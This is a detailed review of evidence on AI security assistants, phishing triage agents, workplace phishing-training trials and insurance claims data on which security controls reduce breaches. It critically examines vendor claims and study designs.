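The e-book's claim closest to a security outcome is a reduction of up to 75 per cent in "breach-related cost exposure". Forrester Consulting produced this figure for Microsoft in a study of Defender. According to the e-book's small print, the figure is for a fictional retail company with 10,000 employees and $5 billion in revenue, modelled on interviews with customers about their experience.

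### The Phishing Triage Agent

Phishing emails try to trick people into revealing passwords, sending money or opening malware. Many companies ask staff to report suspicious emails, and a large company can receive hundreds or thousands of reports a week, mostly about harmless emails. Microsoft's Phishing Triage Agent classifies each reported email and closes the reports on those it labels harmless, so analysts see only the rest.

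Bono (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, tested the agent with 167 professional analysts from outside Microsoft. Each triaged 25 emails drawn from a pool of 93 that Microsoft employees had reported, 11 of which were malicious. Chance assigned the analysts to one of three conditions:

- 52 analysts saw the emails in random order, with no mention of AI.
- 56 analysts saw the emails that the agent considered malicious first, along with its verdict and a short explanation for every email.
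- 59 analysts saw the emails in the same order as the 56, but did not know that an agent had sorted them.

The agent classified all 93 emails correctly, so Bono planted errors to see how analysts would react. Each queue contained one malicious email that the agent appeared to have cleared and one harmless email that it appeared to have flagged.

The emails and the analysts' experience were real, but the working conditions were artificial. Analysts worked in survey software, from screenshots and cleaned-up files, and knew nothing about the senders' usual dealings with the company. One email in five was malicious, compared with about one in eight in Microsoft's live sample. Microsoft also chose the emails, decided which were malicious, wrote the agent's mistakes and set the pay.

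Bono reports that analysts with the agent found up to 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute. The figure is partly an estimate, because the analysts worked through all 25 emails and Bono calculated how they would have done if they had seen only those the agent flagged. When 11.8 per cent of emails are malicious, an analyst without the agent opens eight or nine emails for each malicious one, while an analyst with a perfect filter opens only one. Bono attributes 83 per cent of the gain to the shorter queue and 17 per cent to the agent's verdicts and explanations.

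The gain depends on how common malicious emails are and how often the agent is right:

| Share of emails that are malicious | Agent's accuracy | Malicious emails found per minute, relative to no agent |
|---|---|---|
| 11.8% | No mistakes | 6.5 times |
| 11.8% | 80% precision and recall | 5.0 times |
| 20% | No mistakes | 4.0 times |
| 20% | 80% precision and recall | 3.1 times |

The 6.5-fold gain assumes a perfect agent. A perfect score on 11 malicious emails is not strong evidence of this, because an agent with a true detection rate of 76 per cent would achieve it about one time in twenty. Bono reports that Microsoft measured precision and recall close to 80 per cent on larger samples. A fivefold gain is therefore a better guess, and still a large one. Microsoft's e-book uses the higher figure, which it presents as "550% faster malicious email detection".

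Analysts who went through the whole queue with the agent's verdicts took 50.5 minutes on average, against 56.9 for analysts with no AI, and the difference was not statistically significant. They did spend 53 per cent more time on each malicious email. The large gain in speed appears only if nobody reviews the emails that the agent has cleared.

The 77 per cent improvement in verdict accuracy also assumes a perfect agent that closes harmless emails by itself. It is a rise from 0.53 to 0.93 in F1, a score that combines precision and recall. With an 80 per cent accurate agent, the improvement is 48 per cent. Part of it may come from the pay scheme, which gave four points for recognising a malicious email and one for recognising a harmless one. Under that scheme, analysts maximise their points by flagging every email with more than a one-in-five chance of being malicious. Analysts without AI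 flagged about a third of the harmless emails, which lowered their precision.

Missed attacks matter more than precision. Analysts found 79 per cent of malicious emails without the agent and 70 per cent with an agent that was 80 per cent accurate. After adjusting for experience, Bono puts the drop at 4 percentage points and treats it as no loss of protection because it was not statistically significant. But the trial was too small to rule out a real loss. The p-value of 0.497 implies a plausible range from about 15 points worse to 8 points better, and Bono had set out to test whether the share of malicious emails found would stay within 3 points.

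The planted errors help explain how such losses could happen. When the agent had wrongly cleared a malicious email, 46 per cent of the analysts who saw its verdict missed the email too, against 17 per cent of those without AI. Bono concludes that there is little point in analysts reviewing cleared emails, since they mostly agree with the agent. However, more than half of the analysts who saw the wrong verdict still caught the mistake, which they could not do if the agent closed the email by itself.

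Suppose that staff report 1,000 emails in a week, of which 118 are malicious. On these figures, a team without the agent would miss about 25 of the malicious emails, and a team with an 80 per cent accurate agent would miss about 35 but finish in a fraction of the time. The agent may help a company that has no time to read the reports, but the benefit is less clear for one that already reads them carefully.

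### Evidence from outside Microsoft

Analysts who can keep asking an assistant for more information may not do better. In *ContextBuddy*, Singh, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2025) tested an assistant that picks out the most relevant data about a network alert. Most of the 13 participants were new to the work, and 12 had never used an intrusion detection system. Each classified four alerts without the assistant, four using only the data it had selected, and four with the option to switch between its selection and the full data.

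Participants got 65.4 per cent of the alerts right alone and 86.5 per cent with the one-off selection. When they could go back and forth, accuracy fell back to 65.4 per cent. In the difficult cases, the two views gave them conflicting or uncertain evidence, and some followed the assistant while others trusted their own reading. But everyone did the back-and-forth condition last, so tiredness may explain some of the fall. The gain from the one-off selection was 11 more correct answers out of 52, seven of them on one type of deceptive false alarm that nobody recognised in the other conditions. The result is a reason to test assistants the way analysts use them, with follow-up questions, but it is too small to be conclusive.

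How an assistant presents its reasoning also affects analysts' accuracy. Rajhans (2025), in *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces*, gave 24 analysts and graduate students simulated alerts with different kinds of explanation. They got 71 per cent right with a short written explanation and 82 per cent with a confidence bar plus an explanation they could open. Novices tended to accept the written explanations too readily. This fits Bono's result, since his agent also justified its verdicts in fluent prose. Rajhans works for the vendor Palo Alto Networks, and the experiment had no condition without AI, so it cannot show that AI helped.

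Banstola and colleagues provide the closest look at a working security operations centre. Two doctoral students spent 14 months there as analysts and built an AI companion that investigates an alert and drafts the report. Six experienced analysts used it on 108 tickets (each an alert and its paperwork) between late April and the end of July 2026. They used at least part of the draft in 91 per cent of cases but agreed with its verdict in only 67 per cent. The companion was often uncertain when the analysts were not, including in 15 cases involving a type of network tunnel. The analysts knew that students commonly set up such tunnels, but the companion could not get that information from its tools.

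Analysts trusted the companion much more once it attached screenshots from the original sources, because they could check its evidence without repeating the lookups. In one case, it invented a suspicious web address, and an analyst discovered this only by asking where the address came from.

Banstola and colleagues estimate that the companion saved its three main users 30 to 50 per cent of their time per ticket. Nobody had timed the manual work, so they compared recorded times with what analysts remembered, and Microsoft's novices had overestimated their savings sevenfold. One analyst, who had estimated that a routine ticket took 8 minutes by hand and a complex one 20 to 30, took a median of 20.6 minutes per ticket with the companion. The analysts chose which tickets to give the companion, and the researchers had built it themselves and changed it during the study. The researchers list these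 limits and add that nobody independently checked whether the verdicts were correct.

Other researchers test agents on alerts they know to be real attacks or false alarms. In *SIR-Bench*, Begimher, Leo and colleagues (2026) tested an agent built by their employer, Amazon Web Services, on 794 simulated incidents. It recognised 97.1 per cent of the attacks and dismissed 73.4 per cent of the false alarms. For comparison, they say human analysts recognise 85 to 90 per cent of attacks and dismiss 70 to 80 per cent of false alarms.

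No human worked on the 794 incidents, however. The human figures come from operational data on analysts handling different cases under time pressure. An operations centre also learns about a missed attack only if somebody discovers it later, so its detection rate is hard to know. The comparison might still be right, but having a few dozen analysts work through a sample of the same incidents would have been a much better test.

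Other agents have done far worse. Tsegai and colleagues replayed four days of recorded activity from a simulated company network, including a staged attack, and gave 1,247 alerts to agents built in five common ways. Each design missed between 40 and 70 per cent of the attack alerts. Agents often took an empty search result as evidence that an alert was harmless. Asking an agent to review its own decision made the results worse. In one design, the reviews corrected 16 errors and introduced 79.

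A new design, in which one agent must challenge another's conclusion before a third decides, missed only 3.1 per cent. But Tsegai and colleagues developed it after studying failures on the same alerts, so it needs a test on new ones. Of the 225 attack alerts, 220 came from the attacker's early scanning of websites and only two from the later step of gaining higher privileges. A missed scan may do no harm if an analyst catches a later step.

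### From faster triage to fewer breaches

For an assistant to prevent breaches, every step in the table has to hold. The studies above mostly measure the early ones.

| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Analysts finish a task faster or more accurately with AI | Microsoft's randomised trials, in artificial conditions |
| The gain carries over to a working centre | An association in Bono, Grana and Xu's comparison; estimates from three analysts in Banstola and colleagues' study |
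| Analysts use the time saved to look at more alerts, or to look harder | More time per malicious email in Bono's trial; not measured in a working centre |
| The centre misses fewer real attacks | Trials and simulations only, with mixed results |
| The centre stops attackers sooner, before serious harm | Not measured |
| The organisation suffers fewer or less harmful breaches | Not measured |

Whether saved time leads to more detection depends partly on the backlog. A centre that already opens every alert within minutes gains little from faster analysts. Even the extensive AI users in IBM's study took months to find and contain a breach. Delays that long probably come less from the minutes spent on each alert than from attacks that raised no alert or whose alerts somebody dismissed. Managers may also use the saved time to employ fewer analysts. One analyst at Banstola's university said the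 companion left more time for "going more in depth on the ticket", but the study did not measure what the extra depth uncovered.

A centre with a large backlog has more to gain. Suppose, for illustration, that it receives 500 alerts a day and has time to open 300, picked at random. If Copilot cuts the time per alert by 23 per cent, the team can open 390. Suppose also that analysts recognise 80 per cent of the attacks among the alerts they open, and stop every attack they recognise. The chance of stopping an attack that raises an alert then rises from

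0.60 × 0.80 = 48 per cent to 0.78 × 0.80 = 62 per cent.

If 40 of every 100 attacks raise an alert, the team stops 25 of the 100 instead of 19. Breaches fall from 81 to 75, a drop of about 7 per cent.

If analysts who rely on the assistant recognise only 62 per cent of the attacks they open, instead of 80, the team stops no more attacks than before. In Bono's trial, when the agent wrongly cleared malicious emails, analysts who saw its verdict recognised 54 per cent of them, compared with 83 per cent without AI. An assistant that is usually right would cause a smaller loss overall, but its effect on breaches depends on its errors as well as its speed.

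A 7 per cent reduction would also be very hard to observe. At a yearly breach risk of one in ten, an evaluator would need about 28,000 organisations with the tool and as many without it. A trial would need far fewer to measure intermediate steps, such as how long intruders stay in a network and how many attacks analysts first dismiss as harmless. Microsoft could run one by switching Copilot on for customers in random order. It is better placed than most vendors to do this because it already holds incident data from many customers and now includes Copilot in one of its large business subscriptions.

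## Phishing training in randomised field trials

Analysts in Microsoft's trials worked in artificial conditions. Researchers have run randomised trials in ordinary workplaces on an older product, training staff to spot phishing emails. Most of this training has not used AI, and the large trials tested ordinary videos, web pages and quizzes. The trials still show what can happen when researchers test a vendor's promise on people doing their normal jobs.

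Many employers require a yearly security course. They also send staff simulated phishing emails, and anyone who clicks the link sees a page explaining the mistake. Researchers call this second method embedded training.

### KnowBe4's phish-prone percentage

KnowBe4, an American training vendor with more than 70,000 customers, publishes yearly figures on the share of its customers' staff who fall for simulated phishing emails, which it calls the "phish-prone percentage". According to KnowBe4 (2026), the average is 33.2 per cent before training, 20.1 per cent after 90 days and 4.2 per cent after a year. The press release calls this a 79 per cent fall, while KnowBe4's *2026 Phishing by Industry Benchmarking Report* (2026), a blog post from the same day, calls it 87 per cent. A fall from 33.2 to 4.2 is 87 per cent, and the 79 per cent figure matches the fall from the 90-day average.

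According to its *Phishing by Industry Benchmarking Report* (2025), KnowBe4 measures the rate at which employees fall for simulated phishing emails before any training, within 90 days of training, and again after a year or more. It has no comparable untrained group, so the figures cannot show how the rate would have changed without training. ITPro's *Employee phishing training is working* nevertheless reported the 2025 figures as evidence that training can cut the rate by 80 per cent.

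The click rate also depends heavily on which emails people receive. In a trial at UC San Diego Health, a large hospital system, 1.8 per cent of recipients clicked on a fake notice about their Outlook password and 30.8 per cent on one about holiday policy. At those rates, a company that sent its staff the holiday email in January and the password email in December would record a 94 per cent fall in clicks without training anyone.

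In the KnowBe4 white paper *Data Confirms Value of Security Awareness Training and Simulated Phishing*, Grimes and Kraemer counted every simulated email equally, however difficult it was. They argue that this understates the benefit, because KnowBe4 advises customers to make the tests harder over time. That would be true of customers who follow the advice, but the paper does not report how many do. Its results do show that the choice of email matters. When KnowBe4's AI feature picked the emails, 7.1 per cent of tests ended in failure, compared with 2.7 per cent when administrators picked them or the software chose at random.

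The sample also changes. The 2023 starting rate covered everyone tested, while the later rates covered only people who had received training. In their own analysis, Grimes and Kraemer also left out archived users and accounts that were no longer active and paid for. Suppose half of a vendor's customers start at 50 per cent and the other half at 16 per cent, an average of 33. If training does nothing and the worse half cancel within the year, the average among the remaining customers is 16 per cent.

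Following the same people over time gives a much smaller improvement. Among the 32.6 million users in the white paper, 12.8 per cent failed their first test and 8.2 per cent their latest, a fall of about a third. The paper doesn't explain why this starting rate is so far below 33 per cent. Perhaps many of these users joined companies that were already running the programme.

Grimes and Kraemer also conclude that more frequent testing works better, since people tested weekly failed far less often than people tested less than once a quarter. However, the weekly group already did better on its first test, failing 9.0 per cent of the time against 13.9 per cent, so companies that test weekly were apparently different to begin with. The weekly group did improve much more afterwards, but people who see a simulated email every week may be learning to recognise simulated emails rather than real phishing.

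### The trial at UC San Diego Health

*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) reports on 19,789 employees of a hospital system, which randomly assigned them to five groups of about 3,950. For eight months in 2023, each employee received about one simulated phishing email a month. Control-group members who clicked saw only an error page. In the other four groups, those who clicked saw either a page of tips or an interactive exercise with questions, each in a general version or one adapted to the email they had clicked.

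The rates below are simple averages over the ten emails in the trial.

| Group | Average share who clicked |
|---|---|
| Control (error page) | 13.8% |
| General tips | 12.2% |
| General interactive exercise | 11.9% |
| Tips adapted to the email | 12.0% |
| Interactive exercise adapted to the email | 12.1% |

On average, the trained groups clicked 1.7 percentage points less often than the control group. After adjusting for the emails and other factors, Ho and colleagues estimated that training reduced the odds of clicking by 9.5 per cent, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 per cent. Training therefore probably had an effect, so the headline of UC San Diego's announcement, *Cybersecurity Training Programs Don't Prevent Employees from Falling for Phishing Scams*, slightly overstates the result.

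A reduction this small does little to stop an attacker who needs only one person to click. If ten employees receive the same email and decide independently, the chance that at least one of them clicks is

1 − (1 − 0.138)¹⁰ ≈ 77 per cent without training and 1 − (1 − 0.120)¹⁰ ≈ 72 per cent with it.

With a hundred recipients, a click is practically certain in both cases.

Ho and colleagues offer two reasons for the weak effect. First, embedded training reaches only the people who click, typically about a tenth of staff in any one exercise, although 56 per cent clicked at least once over the eight months. Second, the people it reaches mostly ignore it. More than half of training sessions ended within 10 seconds, and people completed only 24 per cent.

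Employees who had completed an interactive exercise were 19 per cent less likely to fail later tests than those who had started one and not finished. The exercise may have helped, or people who finish such exercises may be more careful anyway. Ho and colleagues think the exercise probably helped, because those who finished the page of tips did no better than those who abandoned it. But careful people might be drawn to one format more than the other, and only a trial that got everyone to finish could settle the question.

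Having recently taken the hospital's annual course, which used KnowBe4's material, made no detectable difference either. Employees who had taken it in the past month clicked about as often as those who had last taken it more than a year before. Everyone had to take the course, so there was no untrained group for comparison.

### Two other workplace trials

An earlier trial had found that training could backfire. Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun (2021), in *Phishing in Organizations*, worked with a company whose businesses included logistics and finance. Between July 2019 and October 2020, the company sent eight simulated phishing emails to each of 14,733 employees. A random half saw a training page, which they could choose to read, whenever they fell for one. This half clicked on 6.1 per cent of the emails (3,593 clicks) and the other half on 5.2 per cent (3,087 clicks).

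A questionnaire suggested one explanation. Of the respondents who remembered the training page, 43 per cent said it had made them feel safe, and 40 per cent took it as a sign that the company was protecting them from bad emails. Only 151 employees completed the questionnaire, so this explanation is no more than a plausible guess.

In the same trial, employees who saw a short warning above the simulated emails saying that the message looked suspicious clicked 1,427 times, against 3,964 times in an equally large group that saw no warning. The method could evidently detect a strong effect. However, the warnings appeared only on the simulated emails, so some staff may have learned that a warning meant a test. In normal use, warnings would also appear on harmless messages, and people might start to ignore them.

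*Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work* (Rozema and Davis, 2025) reports a trial with 12,511 employees of an American financial technology company. One group watched videos and took a quiz, another also did interactive exercises, and a control group had no training until afterwards. Each person then received one simulated phishing email. Training had no statistically significant effect on how often people clicked or reported the email. The click rate rose from 7 to 15 per cent with the difficulty of the email.

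Their title claims more than the trial can support. The control group had only 462 people, because the company required most staff to take the training on time. With about one person in ten clicking, the margin of error on the comparison is nearly 3 percentage points either way, so an effect as small as the one at UC San Diego Health would probably have gone unnoticed. *Does Phishing Training Work?*, a poster apparently based on about 4,000 people from the same trial, had reported that "training has an impact" and that interactive training raised reporting by 37 per cent. That effect did not hold up in the full sample.

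### Why surveys and trials disagree

Comparisons between organisations tend to favour training. A study of 7,089 Korean organisations by Kweon and co-authors, cited by Ho and colleagues, found fewer security incidents where staff spent more time on training. The insurance broker Marsh has also associated training with lower losses, and IBM lists it among the factors associated with cheaper breaches.

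Confounding could produce such a pattern even if training did nothing. Suppose that 500 of 1,000 firms are careful about security and 500 are not. Each year, 4 per cent of the careful firms and 12 per cent of the careless ones suffer a breach, whether or not they train their staff. Careful firms are also more likely to buy training:

| | Firms that train | Firms that don't train |
|---|---|---|
| Careful firms | 400, with 16 breaches | 100, with 4 breaches |
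| Careless firms | 150, with 18 breaches | 350, with 42 breaches |
| All firms | 550, with 34 breaches (6.2%) | 450, with 46 breaches (10.2%) |

A survey of these firms would find 40 per cent fewer breaches among those that train. A trial inside one firm avoids the problem of comparing different firms, because trained and untrained employees have the same email filters, managers and budget.

Confounding in one organisation's records can make training look harmful, because embedded training goes to the people who have just clicked. In *Breaking Bad Email Habits*, Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues (2026) studied 17 simulated campaigns covering 19,341 employees at an American university. Of those who clicked on one email and saw the training page, 20 per cent clicked on the next, compared with 9 per cent of the others. Most of this gap came from lasting differences between people. After adjusting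 for these differences, Hydari and colleagues estimated that clicking and then seeing the page raised the chance of another click by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points. Employees were not assigned to training at random, so the estimate depends on how well the adjustment worked.

Surveys might also pick up benefits that the trials missed. An employee who quickly reports a phishing email can protect the whole company, including untrained colleagues, and comparing clicks would not reveal this. Lain and colleagues found that about 10 per cent of reports arrived within five minutes, fast enough to help. But Rozema and Davis found no significant effect of training on reporting, and Ho and colleagues did not study it. Confounding seems more likely to explain most of the disagreement.

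### What the trials leave open

In an email to SC Media about the UC San Diego trial, reported in *Does cybersecurity awareness training deliver any value?*, Grimes objected that such studies are limited and never run training the way KnowBe4 recommends, with tests at least once a month. The hospital system did send emails about monthly. Grimes has a better case on the lessons. KnowBe4 also advises giving all staff a short lesson every month, but the hospital's embedded training reached only those who clicked. None of the three trials tested the full programme. KnowBe4 could test it by asking some customers to leave out a random tenth of their staff for six months.

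Grimes also wrote that fewer than 3 per cent of KnowBe4's customers had ever had a data breach while customers, whereas 4 in 10 companies have one every year. The two figures can hardly measure the same thing. Grimes puts the share of breaches caused by social engineering (tricking people, as phishing does) at 70 to 90 per cent. If training stopped all of these, between 4 and 12 per cent of otherwise typical companies would still have a breach every year. His white paper with Kraemer is more cautious. It says a comparison with non-customers facing real attacks would be "the ultimate data", but that KnowBe4 has no data on non-customers.

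Like KnowBe4's figures, the trials rely on a proxy measure, clicks on simulated emails. Ho and colleagues counted every click as a failure, though many real attacks succeed only if the victim also types in a password or opens a file. In the trial by Lain and colleagues, at most 73 per cent of clicks led to a dangerous step of this kind. Even a stolen password may be useless if the company requires a second proof of identity. None of the trials measured breaches, because they are too rare in a single company to compare between groups. The control groups were not entirely untrained, since everyone at the hospital took the annual course and the error page may have made some people suspicious.

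### Training written by AI

Vendors now promise that AI will make training work better. In a 2026 blog post, KnowBe4 says that the organisations with the strongest results use AI-powered training that adapts to each employee. The post gives no figures comparing these organisations with other customers, and organisations that buy the newest tools may differ in other ways too.

The largest experiment so far on AI-written phishing training provides little evidence that personalisation helps. In *Improving Phishing Resilience with AI-Generated Training* (Greco, Desolda and colleagues, 2025), a language model wrote lessons for 480 people across two studies. Participants sorted emails into phishing and legitimate before and after a lesson. They improved in every condition, but lessons tailored to a participant's psychological profile worked no better than general ones, and an 18-minute lesson worked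 only modestly better than a 9-minute one. Because everyone received AI-written lessons, the improvement could partly come from practice at the sorting task, and the studies don't show whether AI writes better lessons than people do. Participants' personalities predicted how much they liked the training but not how much they learned, so satisfaction surveys may be a poor guide to whether training works.

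A smaller pilot, *Enhancing User Resilience Against AI-Augmented Phishing* (2026), found more promising results. People who used a customised AI trainer improved their quiz scores by 20 to 25 per cent, while a group using training from the vendor Mimecast made modest gains. The AI group had only 18 members, all from an academic setting, and the pilot did not measure behaviour at work.

Other researchers have called for more tailored training but have not yet tested it at work. BIFOLD (2026), a German AI research institute, recommends including personalised attacks in awareness training, following a large study of phishing emails written by language models. *Engineered Persuasion* (2026) lists a comparison of role-tailored and generic training as a next step. No randomised trial of AI-written or AI-personalised workplace training appears to have come out by December 2026. The closest evidence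 is from UC San Diego Health, where people adapted the lessons to each email without AI. The click rate, averaged over the ten emails, was 12.0 per cent with both the adapted and the general lessons.

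## Insurance claims as a record of real breaches

Breaches are too rare in a single company for the phishing trials to have measured them, but an insurer covers thousands of companies. Cyber insurance pays for losses such as ransoms, stolen funds, rebuilt computers and lawsuits, so most claims record a real loss. The insurer also knows something about each client's defences before anything goes wrong, because applicants answer questions about their security and some insurers scan the systems applicants expose to the internet, such as mail servers.

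Insurers have a reason to interpret claims data correctly, because an insurer that misjudges which defences work will charge the wrong prices. *Strengthening Cyber Resilience Through Insurance* (Pain and Romanosky, 2026), written for an insurance industry think tank, points out that an insurer gains whenever its clients' losses fall, while a vendor's warranty covers at most its own product.

Expert opinion is a poor substitute for insurance claims data. Axon, Erola and colleagues (2021), in *Practitioners' Views on Cybersecurity Control Adoption and Effectiveness*, asked 30 practitioners to rate 20 security controls. A majority rated each control effective or very effective. When asked to name the three best, no more than seven practitioners chose the same control.

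Insurance claims are an imperfect record of breaches. At-Bay, an American insurer that also sells security services, counts lawsuits over tracking software on clients' websites as claims, though they involve no attacker. Third-party claims against its clients rose 70 per cent in 2025 and drove much of a 7 per cent rise in all claims, according to At-Bay's *InsurSec Report 2026* (2026). Theft of designs may never lead to a claim. Only about a tenth of small and medium-sized firms worldwide have cyber insurance, as Pain and Romanosky note, and those that buy it may be more careful than the rest.

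### Eighteen studies of what works

The fullest review of this evidence is Woods and Seymour's *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* (2024). A 2021 academic review that Woods co-wrote had concluded that the available evidence could not show which security measures reduce harm. Woods and Seymour added reports from insurers, brokers and security companies, which know about incidents that never become public.

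Woods and Seymour accepted a study only if its data came from real systems exposed to real attackers, it examined security controls, procedures or technologies, and its outcome mattered to the whole organisation. The last criterion excluded, for example, tests of whether an antivirus program detects particular malware. Eighteen studies qualified, 11 from industry and 7 from universities. From these, Woods and Seymour extracted 128 variables, each with a number describing how it related to the outcome. Because the studies had used different methods, their effect sizes were not comparable, so Woods and Seymour looked for controls that repeatedly came near the top within individual studies.

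Reducing the attack surface, meaning everything an attacker could reach, came first. An organisation can do this by hardening its systems, which means closing ports (the openings through which a computer accepts connections), switching off unneeded services and replacing weak default settings. But much of the attack surface depends on the organisation's size. In one study of web hosting companies, the number of internet addresses and domains a company managed explained 71 per cent of the variation in abuse of its network. Adding dozens of security indicators explained only another 3 per cent.

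Installing security patches quickly came second. Coalition, another insurer that scans its clients, found that firms with one unresolved critical vulnerability were 33 per cent more likely to make a claim. Firms running software its maker no longer supported were 3.69 times as likely to make one.

Woods and Seymour found no "silver bullet" and little evidence about off-the-shelf products such as particular firewalls or antivirus programs. How well an organisation ran a security control seemed to matter more than whether it had one.

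### Marsh's ratios

The largest effects in the review came from the insurance broker Marsh. For Marsh McLennan's *Using data to prioritize cybersecurity investments*, its parent company matched clients' answers to a security questionnaire with American claims from November 2020 to November 2021. It also counted incidents that clients had reported but that caused no insured loss. For each yes-or-no question, it calculated a "signal strength":

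signal strength = share of "no" firms with a claim / share of "yes" firms with a claim

If 10 per cent of firms without a control made a claim and 5 per cent of firms with it did, the signal strength would be 2.

| Control | What the firm said it had | Signal strength | Fewer claims than firms without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardening | Tools that enforce chosen settings on its systems | 5.58 | 82% |
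| Privileged access management | Software that controls administrator rights on staff computers | 2.92 | 66% |
| Endpoint monitoring | Advanced security software on its computers | 2.23 | 55% |
| Training | Simulated phishing at least once a year | 1.76 | 43% |
| Multi-factor authentication | A second proof of identity for remote access, administrators and critical data | 1.44 | 31% |

The figure for hardening depends on very few firms, because 96 per cent already had it. If Marsh had studied 1,000 firms and 3 per cent of those with hardening had made a claim, a ratio of 5.58 would mean about seven claims among the 40 firms without it. With three fewer claims among those 40, the ratio would have been 3.3.

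Marsh also tested each control by itself, ignoring whatever else the firm had. Firms with one control tend to have others, which inflates each ratio, and IBM's list of cost savings has the same overlap. Marsh McLennan therefore warns against multiplying the ratios. Multiplying all five would imply that a firm with all five controls was 92 times less likely to make a claim, which is not believable. Confounding can also hide a benefit. Woods and Seymour point out that financial firms buy the best controls and still suffer many attacks, because criminals target them more.

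Phishing training gives a rough idea of how misleading these ratios can be. Firms that ran simulated phishing had 43 per cent fewer claims, while training in the trial at UC San Diego Health cut clicks by about 12 per cent. The comparison is loose because the trial's control group also received simulated emails, but much of the 43 per cent is probably due to other differences between firms that run such exercises and firms that don't.

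### The multi-factor authentication puzzle

Multi-factor authentication had the weakest effect of the eleven controls that Woods and Seymour compared in Marsh's data, although it looks extremely effective in studies of accounts. A Microsoft study in the review found that it cut the risk of account takeover by 99 per cent. Google found that prompts on a user's own device stopped 94 per cent of phishing attacks and 76 per cent of targeted ones.

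Marsh asked separately about requiring a second proof of identity for remote access, administrators' accounts and critical data. The signal strength was 1.25 for remote access, but 0.85 for administrators' accounts and 0.84 for critical data. A figure below 1 means that firms with the control made more claims, in these cases nearly a fifth more. Only firms that answered yes to all three questions reached 1.44.

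Woods and Seymour suggest that companies lose much of the benefit of a second proof of identity by using it inconsistently. Suppose a firm has 200 accounts, each with a 1 per cent chance of being taken over in a year, and a second proof of identity cuts that chance to 0.01 per cent.

| Accounts protected | Chance that an attacker takes over at least one |
|---|---|
| None | 87% |
| Half | 64% |
| 90 per cent | 20% |
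| All | 2% |

With half its accounts protected, the firm is only about 1.4 times safer than with none, although each protected account is 100 times safer.

They also suggest that Marsh's clients, many of them large, face attackers skilled enough to get around the second proof of identity, for example by hijacking a victim's phone number. A third possibility is that the one-variable test produced a spurious result. The review shows some evidence of confounding elsewhere. Firms with multi-factor authentication paid the ransom in 69 per cent of ransomware cases, against 81 per cent for firms without it. A login check does not restore locked files, so the firms that had it were probably better prepared in general. But better preparation would make multi-factor authentication look more effective than it is, so it cannot explain the weak result in Marsh's data.

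Part of the gap may exist because many attackers never log in to an account at the insured firm. They exploit a flaw in a device, or send a false invoice from a supplier's hijacked mailbox. If three claims in ten began with a stolen password and multi-factor authentication stopped 99 per cent of those, claims would fall by about 30 per cent. The signal strength would then be 1.42, almost exactly what Marsh found, even though the technology had not failed.

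Nearly all of Marsh's clients now use multifactor authentication, which makes it difficult to compare firms with and without it, according to Risk & Insurance's *Analysis Reveals Cybersecurity Controls That Reduce Breach Risk* (2025). Marsh has begun comparing versions instead. Its *Incident response planning emerges as a key cybersecurity control* (2025) reports that firms with phishing-resistant versions were 9 per cent less likely to suffer a breach than firms with weaker ones. Firms that rehearsed their response to a breach were 13 per cent less likely to suffer a serious incident. Marsh credits the good habits that rehearsals encourage, but firms that rehearse may have been more careful to begin with.

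### The searchlight effect

Woods and Seymour warn that researchers have studied the controls that are easiest to measure, a pattern the two call the searchlight effect. A scan from outside can find an open port or an outdated mail server. It usually cannot detect whether anyone watches the alerts, so evidence on monitoring comes from questionnaires, which rely on firms to describe themselves accurately. Most AI security products work inside the network, where outside scans cannot detect them. The lack of claims data about them is therefore not evidence that they fail.

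None of the industry studies went through academic peer review, many leave out details of their methods, and a company is unlikely to publish a finding that its product does not work. Woods and Seymour both have ties to Coalition, whose data they used, although their article reports no conflict of interest.

Woods and Seymour give one reason for trusting the results even though the industry paid for most of the research. The controls that came out best were routine jobs that an IT team can do by following free public advice. Woods and Seymour compare this to studies by the healthcare industry that recommend fresh air, exercise and a balanced diet over expensive treatment.

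The argument has some force, but patching has some commercial sponsors too. Two of the studies behind that finding came from Marsh's work with BitSight and SecurityScorecard, which sell security ratings calculated from outside scans. In the BitSight study, only BitSight's own overall score, which includes patching speed, predicted claims better than patching speed did. The case for patching is stronger because a patch removes a flaw that attackers could otherwise use.

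### Email products and insurance premiums

At-Bay has gone further than other insurers by naming products. Tyra's *Ranking Email Security Solutions* analysed about 40,000 policies from mid-2018 to May 2022. At-Bay repeated the analysis with more data in its *2024 InsurSec Rankings* (2024). The table gives the rate of email-related claims among clients who used each system without a separate email security product.

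| Email system | First ranking | 2024 ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Google Workspace | 0.070% | 0.053% |
| Microsoft 365 | 0.140% | 0.168% |
| Microsoft Exchange, on the firm's own server | 0.189% | 0.180% |

At-Bay does not say what period these rates cover, and they look too low to be yearly. FF News' *1 in 3 Ransomware Claims Started with SonicWall in 2025* (2026) reports that At-Bay's more recent data includes over 6,500 claims in 100,000 policy years (one policy year is one firm insured for a year). That is about 6.5 claims per 100 firms a year, roughly half of which began with email. The ratios between systems are therefore more informative than the rates.

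Google came first in every edition. Tyra cautiously suggested that criminals may prefer to attack Microsoft's customers because there are more of them and they are often larger. Google now offers a copy of the first ranking on its website.

The rankings of add-on email security products are much less stable. Sophos came second of six in the first ranking and last in 2024, on a small sample. It then came first in 2025, according to At-Bay's *Performance of email security slips as email-related cyber incidents increase 30%* (2025). The product may have changed that much, but chance probably explains at least part of the movement. In the first data set, firms that had bought an email security product made more claims overall than firms that had not. Tyra refused to conclude that the products do harm, because larger firms attract more attacks and are more likely to buy protection.

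At-Bay uses these findings to set prices. For a firm with 25 employees, Tyra's colleagues gave these average premiums, based on rates in October 2022:

| Email setup | Average yearly premium |
|---|---|
| Google Workspace, or the security product Mimecast | $5,137 |
| Any other email security product | $6,988 |
| Microsoft 365 alone | $7,603 |
| Microsoft Exchange alone | $9,783 |

The advertised saving of up to 50 per cent comes from comparing the top and bottom rows for larger firms. A 25-person firm with Google paid 32 per cent less than one with Microsoft 365. The published claim rates support only part of that discount. Email accounted for 41 per cent of At-Bay's claims in early 2022, so halving email claims would cut total claims by about a fifth. Email claims also cost less than the average claim, at least in 2025. At-Bay may have priced on data it did not publish, or Google's customers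 may be cheaper to insure for other reasons.

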